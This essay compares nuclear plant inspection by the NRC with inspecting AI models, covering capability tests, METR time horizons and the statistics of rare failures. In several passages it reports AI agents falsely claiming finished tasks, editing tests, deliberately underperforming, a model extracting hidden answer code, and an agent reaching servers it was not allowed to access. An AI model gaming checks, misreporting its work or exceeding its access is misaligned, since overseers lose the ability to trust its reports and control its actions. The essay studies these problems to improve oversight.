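A fixed list can still help detect problems. If the refusal rate falls from 98 to 70 per cent after an update, something has probably gone wrong, just as a sudden drop in the pressuriser level would be worth investigating. A high refusal rate is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

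### A report taken for a fact

Zewe heard Bryan's temperatures in a spoken summary and had no reason to doubt them. Zewe later made a sincere but incorrect report of his own. In the months after the accident, he told colleagues that the crew had raised the emergency cooling to about 1,000 gallons a minute when they switched off the last circulation pumps. In his deposition before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, he accepted that this had not happened. Investigators had studied the level in the tank that supplied the water and found that it did not fit his account.

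An AI agent's statement that it has finished a task is a report of this kind. Suppose a company asks an agent to back up a database and then delete the original, and the agent writes that it has done both. That message comes from the model, not from a sensor on the backup. The agent may have made a complete copy, started one and never checked whether it worked, or made no copy at all. The model's written reasoning is another report by the same system, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on it.

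An AI inspector is in a better position here than the crew at Three Mile Island, because someone can open the backup, count the records and try restoring them without entering a radioactive building. If the inspector samples 200 tasks that agents reported as finished and finds that 14 were not, the false completion rate in the sample is 7 per cent. This method works only for tasks whose results somebody can check. An agent's statement that it had searched some code thoroughly and found no security flaws would be much harder to audit.

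### A valve does not adapt to its gauge

The relief valve would have stuck in the same way with or without an indicator light. After plants installed better detectors, valves did not begin to stick open in new ways that the detectors missed. With ordinary maintenance, a well-chosen sensor from 1980 can do the same job decades later.

AI models can change in response to how people measure them. If a developer rewards an agent whenever a grader accepts its report of a finished task, training strengthens whatever makes reports convincing to the grader, even when they are false. An agent rewarded for passing software tests can learn to edit the tests. Attackers also adapt by studying which requests a filter blocks. So using an indicator may make it unreliable, even if it was reliable when an inspector adopted it.

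One response is to keep some tests secret from the developer and replace them regularly. This helps, but in the nuclear system the company and the regulator can examine the same limit and argue about how it was set, and secret tests lose that advantage. A developer that failed one could fairly complain that it could not see the questions.

Reactor operators adapt to their gauges too, so the contrast is not absolute. At Three Mile Island, they had lived with a leaking valve for so long that they no longer treated a reading of 200°F as a warning. After the accident, though, it was at least clear that the new instruments needed to detect an open valve, water close to boiling and an uncovered core, while there is no comparable list for the safety of an AI model.

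## What resident inspectors do and how the NRC grades what they find

A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works full time at one nuclear plant. Each plant has at least two, and the NRC counted about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Inspectors watch the operators, walk around the equipment and read the plant's records. When they find a fault, the NRC grades it, usually by how much it raised the risk of an accident, and the grade largely determines what the agency does next.

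### Why the NRC put inspectors on site

Until the late 1970s, inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, found that inspectors spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest in the office, preparing for inspections and evaluating them. NRC staff wrote at the time that this approach required "considerable confidence in records", because inspectors had little chance to check a company's work directly.

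A two-year trial of resident inspection began in June 1974, with two inspectors covering four sites from nearby bases. The five commissioners who head the NRC adopted the idea in 1977. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, 20 inspectors took up posts in 1978, and the Three Mile Island accident sped up the expansion to every operating site by 1981. Before that expansion was complete, NRC staff asked for an extra resident inspector for each reactor because their confidence in the companies was "not as high as the staff would like".

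Resident inspectors have a legal right of access under section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations (reproduced on FindLaw). The company must give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or hear them work. Once they have passed the usual security and radiation checks, they can immediately go wherever regular employees can. The company must also keep its staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived.

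The NRC discourages residents from socialising with plant employees and limits how long they can stay at one site, because people who work beside the same colleagues for years may start to see problems the way those colleagues do. The limit was once five years, which the NRC (1997) thought had helped residents stay objective. It later became seven, and in September 2025 the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised it to ten because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old rule forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years. The longer limit should help with recruitment, but it gives residents twice as long as the original rule did to grow too close to the people they inspect.

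### One ordinary day

The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a part of the inspection manual that took effect in July, describes the residents' daily routine. Suppose a resident arrives at a plant with both reactors at full power and no known problems.

The resident inspector starts in the control room. She looks for switches in unexpected positions and readings that are wrong for a reactor at full power, and asks the operators about any alarms. She checks whether a broken component has triggered a repair deadline under the licence. She also looks for slow trends. One of the manual's examples is the temperature in the pipes downstream of relief valves, the kind of reading that the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island explained away.

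This morning the resident inspector is following a rising leak rate. Operators estimate leakage by comparing the water they add to the cooling system with the changes in its tank levels. Over two weeks, the leakage they can't account for has risen from 0.04 to 0.12 gallons a minute, or about 170 gallons a day. A typical licence allows 1 gallon a minute, so the plant is well within its limit. But under the manual, residents should look harder at a worsening trend, especially above 0.1. She checks whether the humidity and radioactivity of the containment air are also rising, and asks how the company plans to find the source.

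At the morning meeting, the resident inspector hears that mechanics will take an emergency pump out of service on the second reactor. She asks whether the plant's risk calculation for the day accounts for the pump's absence. Then she tours a building she has not visited recently, looking for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water, and scaffolding that could get in the way of safety equipment. She also watches for signs of tampering and for workers who seem too tired to do their jobs.

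After lunch, she watches the plant's staff test another emergency pump and compares its flow and vibration with the required values. This is a formal inspection, and its results go into a report, which is not required for the morning's rounds. Under the manual, she should switch to a formal inspection procedure if a single question will take longer than about half an hour.

Finally, she reads the latest entries in the company's corrective action programme, where it logs problems. If she saw a leaking valve on her tour and nobody has reported it, the company may be missing problems or setting its threshold for reporting them too high.

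The NRC budgets 804 hours a year for these routine checks at a two-reactor site, or a little over three hours per working day, shared among the residents. Formal inspections take additional time. A reactor can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, so NRC employees don't see most of what happens at a plant, even though inspectors are based there.

### From a fault to a colour

The Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting operating reactors and deciding how to respond, began in April 2000. It replaced a rating system that had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. The new system has two inputs, performance indicators and inspection findings.

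Performance indicators are statistics that companies report every quarter. One counts unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor that trips four times in 8,000 hours scores 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5, which is above the threshold of 3 and turns the indicator from green to white. Companies submit the data voluntarily, but the law requires it to be complete and accurate, and inspectors check samples against the plant's records.

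Such statistics leave out many important things, including whether a fire door closes properly or a repair was done well. Inspectors check a sample of these in baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record. When they find that the company has fallen short, they decide whether the problem is more than minor and, if so, grade it.

The NRC grades most findings about reactor equipment by how much the problem raised the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC (2006) traces this method to a March 1999 staff paper. The table combines the numerical bands in the NRC (2011) grading manual with the descriptions and responses in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

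| Colour | Significance | Increase in yearly core damage frequency | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in a million | The company fixes the problem under normal inspection |
| White | Low | Over 1 and up to 10 in a million | An extra inspection checks the company's diagnosis and repair |
| Yellow | Moderate | Over 10 and up to 100 in a million | A wider inspection also looks for the same problem elsewhere |
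| Red | High | Over 100 in a million | A broad inspection covers the plant and its safety culture, and the NRC may order a shutdown |

Suppose an emergency pump was broken for 30 days. The plant needs the pump when its normal water supply fails, which happens about once in 20 years. A backup pump can do the same job but fails once in 1,000 attempts. With the first pump broken, this sequence damages the core with a frequency of

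0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000 a year.

If the first pump worked and failed only once in 100 attempts, the figure would be 100 times smaller, so nearly all of the 5 in 100,000 is extra risk. It lasted for only 30 days of the year:

0.00005 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000004, or about 4 in a million.

The finding is white. It would have been green if the pump had been broken for a week, and yellow after 73 days. The color therefore depends on when the pump broke, which often nobody knows. If the pump passed a test 60 days before it failed one, analysts commonly assume that it broke halfway between the two tests, which gives the 30 days used here.

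The backup's failure rate matters just as much. If the backup fails once in 300 attempts instead of once in 1,000, the result is about 14 in a million, and the finding is yellow. Whatever broke the first pump may also have weakened the second, so the company and the NRC can reasonably disagree about the backup's failure rate. Test records for similar pumps may help settle it.

The NRC uses criteria other than this calculation for many faults in security, radiation protection and emergency planning, because a poorly run evacuation drill, for example, does not make core damage more likely. It responds the same way to a white finding from a drill as to one from a pump, but only because it has judged them to be about equally serious.

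### From a colour to a response

The action matrix is a table that sets the NRC's response to a plant's combined results. In column 1, where everything is green, a plant gets only the baseline inspections. White results move it to column 2, one yellow to column 3, and one red or several yellows to column 4. In column 4, the company must usually meet the commissioners within six months and have outsiders assess its safety culture. A plant in column 5 is not allowed to operate. RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025.

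The matrix makes the NRC's response more predictable, because managers who want to depart from it need approval from the agency's top staff official. It also gives companies a strong reason to care about the boundary between green and white.

In January 2026, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) stopped white findings from moving a plant out of column 1 if the company found the problem itself, although inspectors still follow them up. So the broken pump in the example would put the plant in column 2 if a resident discovered it, but not if the company did. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner argued that this encourages companies to look for problems and fix them promptly.

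White findings also no longer move a plant into column 3, however many it has. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a law firm's summary, explains that this is meant to match the response to the significance of each finding. But three separate faults in the middle of the white band, each adding 4 in a million to the risk, together add 12 in a million, which would be yellow if it came from a single fault.

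### The March 2026 revision

On 25 March 2026, the commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. The NRC (2026) estimates that the change will cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent while keeping at least two residents at every plant. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff paper behind the decision, puts the annual hours per site at 1,245, down from 2,018. That reduction includes earlier cuts and a separate plan for security.

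The revision eliminates five of the residents' procedures, which covered flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance effectiveness, plant modifications, and checks on performance indicators. It moves their main requirements into other procedures. Flood barriers, for instance, now come under the procedures for bad weather and equipment alignment. Residents will also help with some inspections that regional specialists used to do alone.

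Security drills will change more slowly. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop the team. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years. The NRC runs them now. According to Morgan Lewis, the companies will run them after the current three-year cycle, while NRC inspectors observe. The NRC staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028.

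The commissioners made two other changes to the staff's proposal. The staff wanted to end a regular team inspection of corrective action programmes, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March kept it, with a smaller team and a visit every three years. The commissioners also moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, roughly 117 fewer than the staff had proposed, though keeping the team inspection restores some hours.

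### The arguments for and against the cuts

Congress and President Trump had both told the NRC to make oversight more efficient, but the NRC staff also argued that plants had become safer. By their figures, the yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Reactors have tripped about half as often since 2020 as they did in the programme's first five years. Findings worse than green were about 70 per cent less common from 2015 onwards than in the 15 years before. Inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent over the whole period.

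The trips are probably the best of this evidence, because a reactor trips whether or not an inspector is looking. Counts of findings are weaker evidence, since they also depend on how hard inspectors look and what they choose to write down. None of the figures shows how much of the improvement came from inspections. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires.

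*NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, by the industry lobby group NEI, points out that more than 1,200 inspection hours a year remain, with more for plants that perform badly. The commissioners also ordered reviews of the new programme and allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

The staff listed several risks in their own proposal. Without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of declining performance.

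In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell voted for most of the changes but objected to some of the reasoning. He called it somewhat misleading to suggest that inspection hours had stayed roughly constant since 2000, because they had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new total is a cut of nearly half from that peak. He also wanted no reduction in the yearly engineering inspection until the NRC had reviewed how well the new version worked, but the commissioners reduced it. He recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting the ones already running.

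Crowell's other concern was a change in what inspectors write down. Under the new rules, a problem with safety equipment generally counts as more than minor only if it actually affects the equipment's performance. If a fault reduces the safety margin but the equipment still works, the company has to correct the fault, though it no longer appears as a finding in a public report. Crowell supported the new threshold because the old one had produced inconsistent decisions. But he warned that an unknown share of problems would now appear only in the companies' own records, and he cited a dissenting staff view that combining the new threshold with the end of the corrective action inspection would let problems grow unnoticed. The commissioners kept a smaller version of that inspection, which addresses part of the objection.

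### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

Crowell listed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as one of the cases that should serve as a warning. In March 2002, workers there were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel, when they found a hole about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the coolant at that spot, and engineers had added it to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure.

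The coolant in this type of reactor contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. Coolant had seeped through the cracked tube and the water had boiled away. The acid left behind had corroded the steel for years, and NRC resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout that time.

They could not see the hole because the head was under insulation inside the containment building, which people rarely enter while the reactor is running. Even during shutdowns, workers had to look at the head through small openings. The unexplained leakage stayed below the licence limit of 1 gallon a minute, so the most relevant control room reading showed no violation.

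Another sign was that rust and boric acid clogged the filters of a radiation monitor so quickly that staff were changing them every other day instead of every month. Boric acid also coated the containment air coolers, and workers saw rust-coloured deposits on the head during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. The residents knew about the filters and coolers, but as at Three Mile Island, people dealt with each symptom separately, and neither the residents nor the company traced the problem to its source.

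The NRC also relied on what the company told it. In 2001, the company assured the agency that it had inspected the head adequately in the past. It later conceded that federal prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million. NRC inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the plant, but this helped little because they had not looked at the head themselves and accepted the company's false account of it.

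The NRC graded the corrosion finding red. The corrosion had gone ungraded for years because the NRC can only grade faults that someone has found.

In May 2004, the NRC added leakage monitoring to the residents' routine and required them to review summaries of the company's corrective actions. A resident who followed today's instructions would have a better chance of connecting a small leak with rust in an air filter. The 2026 revision, however, reduces the hours for a separate inspection of boric acid corrosion. That reduction is reasonable in one respect, since most plants of this type have replaced their reactor heads with ones whose tubes resist cracking. But the early signs at Davis-Besse were dirty filters and coolers that still worked after cleaning, and the new threshold could leave such problems out of public reports.

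### A common scale of risk

Despite these weaknesses, grading lets the NRC compare a broken pump with a corroded reactor head, because both raise the probability of the same outcome. The agency can then send more inspectors to the plant with the larger problem.

AI has no such scale. Suppose an inspector visits a developer and finds two faults. A safety filter was switched off for some customers for 30 days, and an agent used inside the company could reach servers it was not supposed to access. The developer's logs may show exactly how long each fault lasted, but nobody has an equivalent of the 5 in 100,000 in the pump calculation. People have not even agreed on which outcome's probability to calculate, as they have with core damage for reactors. The inspector therefore could not show which fault was worse, or whether ten small faults add up to a large one.

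A regulator could still sort AI findings into colours by judgement, as the NRC does for evacuation drills, and attach a fixed response to each colour. That would make its decisions more consistent. But if a developer argued that its yellow finding should have been white, neither side could look up a failure rate or redo a calculation to settle the dispute.

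## What a capability test can and cannot prove

A capability test examines a model's behaviour to measure how well it can do something, such as finding flaws in software. It is the closest thing an AI inspector has to a pump test. Unlike a pump's flow, which is roughly the same whoever starts the pump, a model's score can depend heavily on how the tester set up the task.

A measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice server. If it gets in without cheating, it can do the task with that prompt, those tools and that amount of computing. If it doesn't get in, the tester has learned only that it failed under those conditions, and it may succeed with a better prompt.

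When a tester checks whether a model can help someone make a weapon, everyone hopes it will fail, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't. This gives a regulator less reassurance than a pump test at a nuclear plant, where the hoped-for result is a success, which is good evidence that the pump can work.

### Getting the best out of a model

Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, so that its score is closer to what it can do. The easiest method is to reword the prompt, for example by explaining the task more clearly or telling the model to check its work. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and found that it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks (METR, 2026). Simpler wording might have turned some of those failures into successes.

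Better tools also raise scores. R&D World gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The model scored 88.8 working alone and 91.9 in a mode that splits the work among several agents. The older GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so changing the software around the model added almost four times as many points as changing the model did. Both models were near the top of the scale, though, so a harder test might have separated them more.

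Testers also limit how much text a model may produce during a task. A model that reaches the limit halfway through fails, even if its approach was sound. A larger computing budget can fix this, but it makes the test more expensive.

Further training is often the most powerful way to reveal what a model can do. The developer gives the model practice at the task or trains away its refusals. Tests score a refusal as a failure, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic therefore used a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training when it simulated a covert influence campaign, according to its *System Card* (2026). An outside tester who can only send requests to a private model has to ask the developer for such a version.

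METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff elicit a model's abilities. They first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks and afterwards check whether it had enough computing budget.

A model might also do badly on purpose, particularly if it recognises that someone is testing it. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in the results. This evidence is useful, but some of it relies on the developer's word.

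### One hundred attempts

Suppose a model breaks into a particular server on 2 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If a model writes working attack code in 2 per cent of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87 per cent of the time. An attacker can see immediately whether the code has broken into the server, so the failures waste little more than computing time. The same success rate would be much less useful for making a dangerous chemical, because someone with 100 recipes, two of them correct, would have to try them in a laboratory to find out which two.

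METR runs each task six times in its standard time-horizon tests. A model that succeeds at a task 2 per cent of the time would fail all six runs about 89 per cent of the time, so the results would usually show no sign of the ability. Running every task 100 times would raise the total from around 1,000 runs to about 17,000.

Attempts are often not independent, however. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it solved the mixed tasks half the time, for an overall success rate of 50 per cent. Ten tries at each task would then solve about two-thirds of the tasks, because retrying would not help with those it never solves. If every attempt at every task instead had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, ten tries would solve 99.9 per cent.

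An inspector therefore needs the results for each task as well as the average. Even then, the model might solve some of the tasks in the "never" group on the fiftieth try.

### When the score is too high

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are real. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that this widely used test of whether models can fix real software bugs had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

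These two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model can solve 60 of a test's 100 problems and has memorised the answers to eight others, so it scores 68. If the automatic checks then wrongly reject eight correct answers, the score falls to 60. That score is right only by luck, and a developer who repaired only the checks would make it less accurate by raising it back to 68.

Memorised answers matter to an inspector because they do not carry over to new problems. Cheating is harder to interpret, because a model that finds a hidden answer key has not done the task but has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which may be just as worrying as being able to do the task.

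### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

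p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

If the horizon is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a two-hour task, 33 per cent on a four-hour task and 80 per cent on a half-hour task. The hours are how long a task would take a person who is new to the project. The model often finishes several times faster.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, checked how uncertainty in the human times affects these figures. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

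Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated some recent horizons, which lowered them by up to 20 per cent.

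So a regulator could rely more on the trend across models than on the figure for any one of them, but a licence would cover a particular model.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were the least certain. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

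| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the safest lower bound, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

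### How METR qualifies its results

METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

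By September, METR was relying mainly on the developer's information for some of these judgements. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. The Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation used five tasks over a similar period. METR (2026) notes that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, which is what a licensing inspector would want to verify.

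The developers also had some control over what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for its September models, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to treat the GPT-5.6 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

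METR's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2, formed in September and published in November, was more tentative. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated time horizons on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. METR had described any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable when measured on the old tasks, so it needed longer tasks.

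The update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are also lower bounds on what the models can do. When staff have to judge the answers, a tester can't run the task 100 times and let a program pick out the successes.

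Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. If METR wanted three skilled people to attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt took 160 hours, about a month of work, it would have to pay for 24,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work for one person. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, as in METR's earlier data, models might solve many of the tasks soon after the last person finished.

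### Safe because incapable

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. The reasoning is that causing the harm would require a certain ability, a model with that ability would do well on certain tests, and this model did badly on them despite a serious effort to elicit the ability. If all of this is true, the regulator doesn't have to trust the model's intentions or the developer's filters.

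Anthropic used this kind of argument for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. The model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1, and these limited how well it could replace scarce human experts.

That is sensible evidence about what the model can do alone or with a novice, but weaker evidence about what a skilled biologist could do with it, because the biologist might notice the model's mistakes and make up for its weaknesses. A test supports an inability argument only if its participants are about as skilled as the people the regulator is worried about.

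In some areas, developers have already stopped arguing that their models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so OpenAI relies on safeguards there. OpenAI still argues that none of the models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Safety margins

Because tests can underestimate a model, a developer can stop treating the model's inability as evidence of safety well before its scores reach a level the developer considers dangerous. This margin can also allow for progress between tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it made an aggressive six-month extrapolation of the time-horizon trend and still judged that the risk from further development was low if trends held. It could not rule out a sudden jump, for example from an algorithmic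 breakthrough.

To see how large a margin might have to be, suppose a regulator decided that a time horizon of 160 hours was dangerous. Better elicitation might double the measured horizon. Six months of progress, at one doubling every four months, would multiply it by about 2.8. The measurement could also be too low by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis. In the worst case these combine to

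2 × 2.8 × 2.3 ≈ 13.

The developer would have to stop relying on the model's inability as evidence of safety at a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which is close to METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating counts as failure. The reactor's trip setting allowed only about 1 per cent for instrument error. The 160-hour figure is also invented, because nobody knows what time horizon makes a model dangerous.

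When a model passes a test that it was supposed to fail, the developer can build a harder test or argue that the old one was easier than causing real harm. Either response may be justified, since passing a written test on weapons is much easier than making a weapon. But if the developer chooses each new test after seeing the last result, it can keep replacing tests indefinitely. A licence could prevent that by stating in advance which results would stop the developer from arguing that the model is unable to cause real harm, and what the developer would then have to do.

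Capability tests eventually become too easy to measure further progress. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was going on "vibes". Anthropic also has internal evidence, so the complaint is a little harsh. In September the company reported that its own measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. But by November, Newsroom America reports, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress. Anthropic's statement may have been correct when it was made, but a regulator could not have relied on it for long.

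An inability argument can also go out of date even if the developer never changes the model's weights. After eight months, an inspector could repeat the tests the model had failed, using the latest agent software and a larger computing budget. If the model passed, the original reason for granting the licence would no longer hold.

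## Unknown test coverage and rare failures

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, it has to show that the model, with its safeguards, won't do so in use. Passing tests can't prove that the model will never fail, however many there are, but the evidence is stronger when there are more tests and they more closely resemble real use.

Coverage is the share of situations in a model's future use that its tests represent. If every test is in English, for instance, requests in Urdu have little or no coverage.

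### Why reactors have a list of accidents and AI models do not

A company applying for a reactor licence has to show that the plant can withstand a set of design-basis accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, a seized pump or a control rod that shoots out of the core. The list is finite because it comes from physics. Fuel overheats when it produces more heat than the coolant removes, and only a limited number of failures or events in a plant can upset that balance. Engineers can use the same equations for a range of pipe breaks and then check the worst one, without running a separate experiment for each.

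The list can still leave out something important. Safety analysis before Three Mile Island had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks like the one from the stuck valve. In 2011, the tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was more than twice as high as the one its owner had planned for. But after each accident, engineers could identify what was missing from the list and add it.

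Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, because users can ask it for anything they can put into words. Suppose a tester describes each request by ten features, such as its language, its subject and the tools available to the model, and allows ten options for each. That makes 10 billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 300 years. Most would never occur in practice, but the tester has no theory for predicting which ones are dangerous.

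### Easy questions and their close variants

Engineers can use one pipe break to represent similar ones because they understand how the plant's response changes with the size of the break. Testers of AI models have no comparable understanding of how a model's response changes between similar questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam rising from them in a picture of coffee mugs. The questions come in families of four close variants.

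The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, and 100 per cent when succeeding at least once was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The gap between the at-least-once score and the consistency score was at least 7.6 percentage points for every model tested and reached 80 points for one.

Kelly and colleagues call the best a model can do its "ceiling" and what it does reliably its "floor". Elicitation is an attempt to find the ceiling. An inspector who wants to know whether a safeguard ever lapses needs to know the floor, and even a small error rate lowers it quickly on long tasks. An agent with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each step right would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time.

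Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8 per cent is not a typical score on easy questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a product that handles only text might do better. These are not safety tests, but they show that a correct answer to one question is weaker evidence about a nearly identical question than most people would expect.

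### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a tester picks 3,000 requests at random from the kind a model receives in use, and the model handles all of them safely. Let p be its true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

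p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. If the model receives 10 million similar requests a day, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to 10,000 failures a day. The tester would need 30 million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day.

A nuclear plant that tested an emergency pump every month would need 250 years to run 3,000 trials, whereas an AI tester might run that many in an afternoon. But the plant in the earlier example needs its pump only about once in 20 years, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 is low enough to be useful. The AI model receives 10 million requests a day, so the same rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are, since 10,000 clumsy answers would do much less damage than 10,000 useful answers about nerve agents.

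The limit rises if the trials are not independent. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by sending 300 prompts ten times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/300, or 100,000 failures a day.

If the grader misses half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials are compatible with 20,000 failures a day. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to look for cheating in old test records. Its staff checked every case they reported, but warned that the software could have missed others.

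### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Tests of a complex agent usually turn up some failures, and the inspector wants to know how many other kinds are still hidden. Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once.

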